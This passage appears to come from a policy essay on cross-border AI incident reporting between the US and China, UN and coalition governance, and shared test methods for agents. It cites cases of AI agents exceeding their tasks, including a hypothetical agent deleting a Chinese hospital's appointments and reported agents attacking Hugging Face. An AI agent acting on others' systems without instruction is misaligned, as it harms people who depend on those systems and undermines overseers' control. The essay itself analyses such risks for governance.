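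Suppose an American company's agent gets into the booking system of a hospital in Chengdu and deletes a day's appointments. The hospital staff can see the damage, but they can't tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning agent caused it. The company's logs may show the cause, but the channel between the American and Chinese governments can't help until the company has read those logs and told the US government what they show.

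Incident reporting by companies to governments is the weak step. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited weeks before it told even a friendly country. American agencies encourage companies to report such incidents, but the new reporting practices are voluntary. In both the United States and China, requiring companies to report quickly to their own government would probably improve the channel more than any technical change to it.

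Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also use the channel to call it an accident. Washington could support its account with the agent's logs, but these might reveal sensitive information about how the company's model works. The verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favour could help here by developing a way to confirm that a log is genuine without handing over everything in it.

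The governments also need a threshold that catches the important cases without overwhelming staff with trivial ones. They could begin with incidents in which an agent affects computers in the other country without being instructed to. This would leave out many dangerous events, but officials could agree on it quickly and add near misses later.

### Whether an alarm has to come first

Some people doubt that rivals will cooperate seriously before something goes badly wrong. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that AI mistakes will repeatedly kill people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. His view has some historical support, since nuclear operators founded their association after Chernobyl and the American reporting system for pilots followed an airliner crash.

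The AI record is more mixed. Biden and Xi reached the nuclear accord without any known accident to prompt it, and the plan for a protocol on best practices came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The incident channel came two months after the attack, which fits the idea that an alarm speeds up cooperation, but the timing alone can't show that the attack caused the agreement.

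An alarming accident may also make talks harder. The Chernobyl reactor did its worst damage in the Soviet Union, so other countries had little reason to think that Moscow had harmed them on purpose. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital, China would suspect that the harm was deliberate. If the two governments had never agreed on how to report accidents, they would have to start negotiating when they trusted each other least.

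Liao does not recommend waiting. He says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wants these developed beforehand. Rivals could develop some of them together, since an invented crisis need not reveal real weapons or plans.

### Coalitions and the United Nations

Other countries can act without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Neither signed the declaration made at the UN on 21 September 2026 or the Paris call of 9 November. A coalition without them still has some power, because its members can set conditions for any system that companies sell on their territory. But most leading models and both large robotaxi fleets come from these two countries. The coalition's inspectors could refuse a finished product, but they would have no right to see how an American or Chinese company tests a model before release.

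The UN includes nearly every country. Its General Assembly has created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and UN meetings on AI are due in December 2026 and May 2027. A scientific panel can't require a company to keep its logs, but it can be useful without a treaty, since countries that distrust one another's institutes may accept a joint summary of the evidence.

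*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing a framework centred on the UN, with widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity". Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and most of the contributors work at Chinese companies and institutions. Its main argument is that data and models cross borders, so no country can escape the risks or control them alone.

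The report cites a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of urgency. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the figures come from an OECD database that relies on news articles, and journalists wrote far more about AI in 2024 than in 2019. Some of the rise must be real, but nobody can tell from this count how much. The report also criticises export controls as an obstacle to cooperation, as the Chinese government does. American officials are therefore unlikely to regard the report as neutral, although this does not refute its case for including everyone.

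The better argument for universal talks is that they would include countries that buy autonomous systems but do not build them. These countries will have to deal with accidents on their own roads and in their own hospitals, often with few inspectors. They also know about local conditions that the builders do not. A shuttle tested in Phoenix, for example, may never have encountered a flooded street or a herd of goats. If these countries join only after the text is finished, they can report such problems but must then wait years for a revision.

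Universal talks, however, involve more than 190 countries, so delegates tend to settle on wording that nobody minds, which is seldom specific enough for engineers to apply. A stronger agreement is unlikely before May because the American president is hostile to global regulation.

### How a small group's standard can spread

A country can work with more than one group. Fort treats the options as parallel tracks and wants the institutes to take part in all of them, so that the results fit together. She also suggests that like-minded states submit their finished standards to the ISO and IEC committee.

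Outsiders may object at this stage because they would receive a text that the drafting countries have already tested, budgeted for and perhaps written into law, and would have little chance of changing it. China might reject a good method simply because the United States and its partners had written it. If the committee adopted the text, trade law could require countries that did not help draft it to apply it to goods.

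The group could avoid some of this by separating the test method from the pass threshold. If like-minded states developed a test of how often an agent goes beyond its task, they could publish the procedure, invite other countries to try it in their own languages, and let each government decide how many failures it will tolerate. A country that accepts one failure in 1,000 runs and another that accepts one in 10,000 could still understand each other's results. Under the rule used for accident-free driving, the stricter country would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the other about 3,000. Not all poorer countries could afford the longer test, so the group would have to share its test records as well as its procedure.

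Secrecy limits this approach. A test loses much of its value once developers can train their models on it, so the group would have to keep some of the tasks private and let outsiders inspect a sample. Outsiders would then have to trust the group about the rest. Independent testers from one country outside the group could check the hidden tasks on behalf of the others, but security services might not allow even that for tasks about hacking or weapons.
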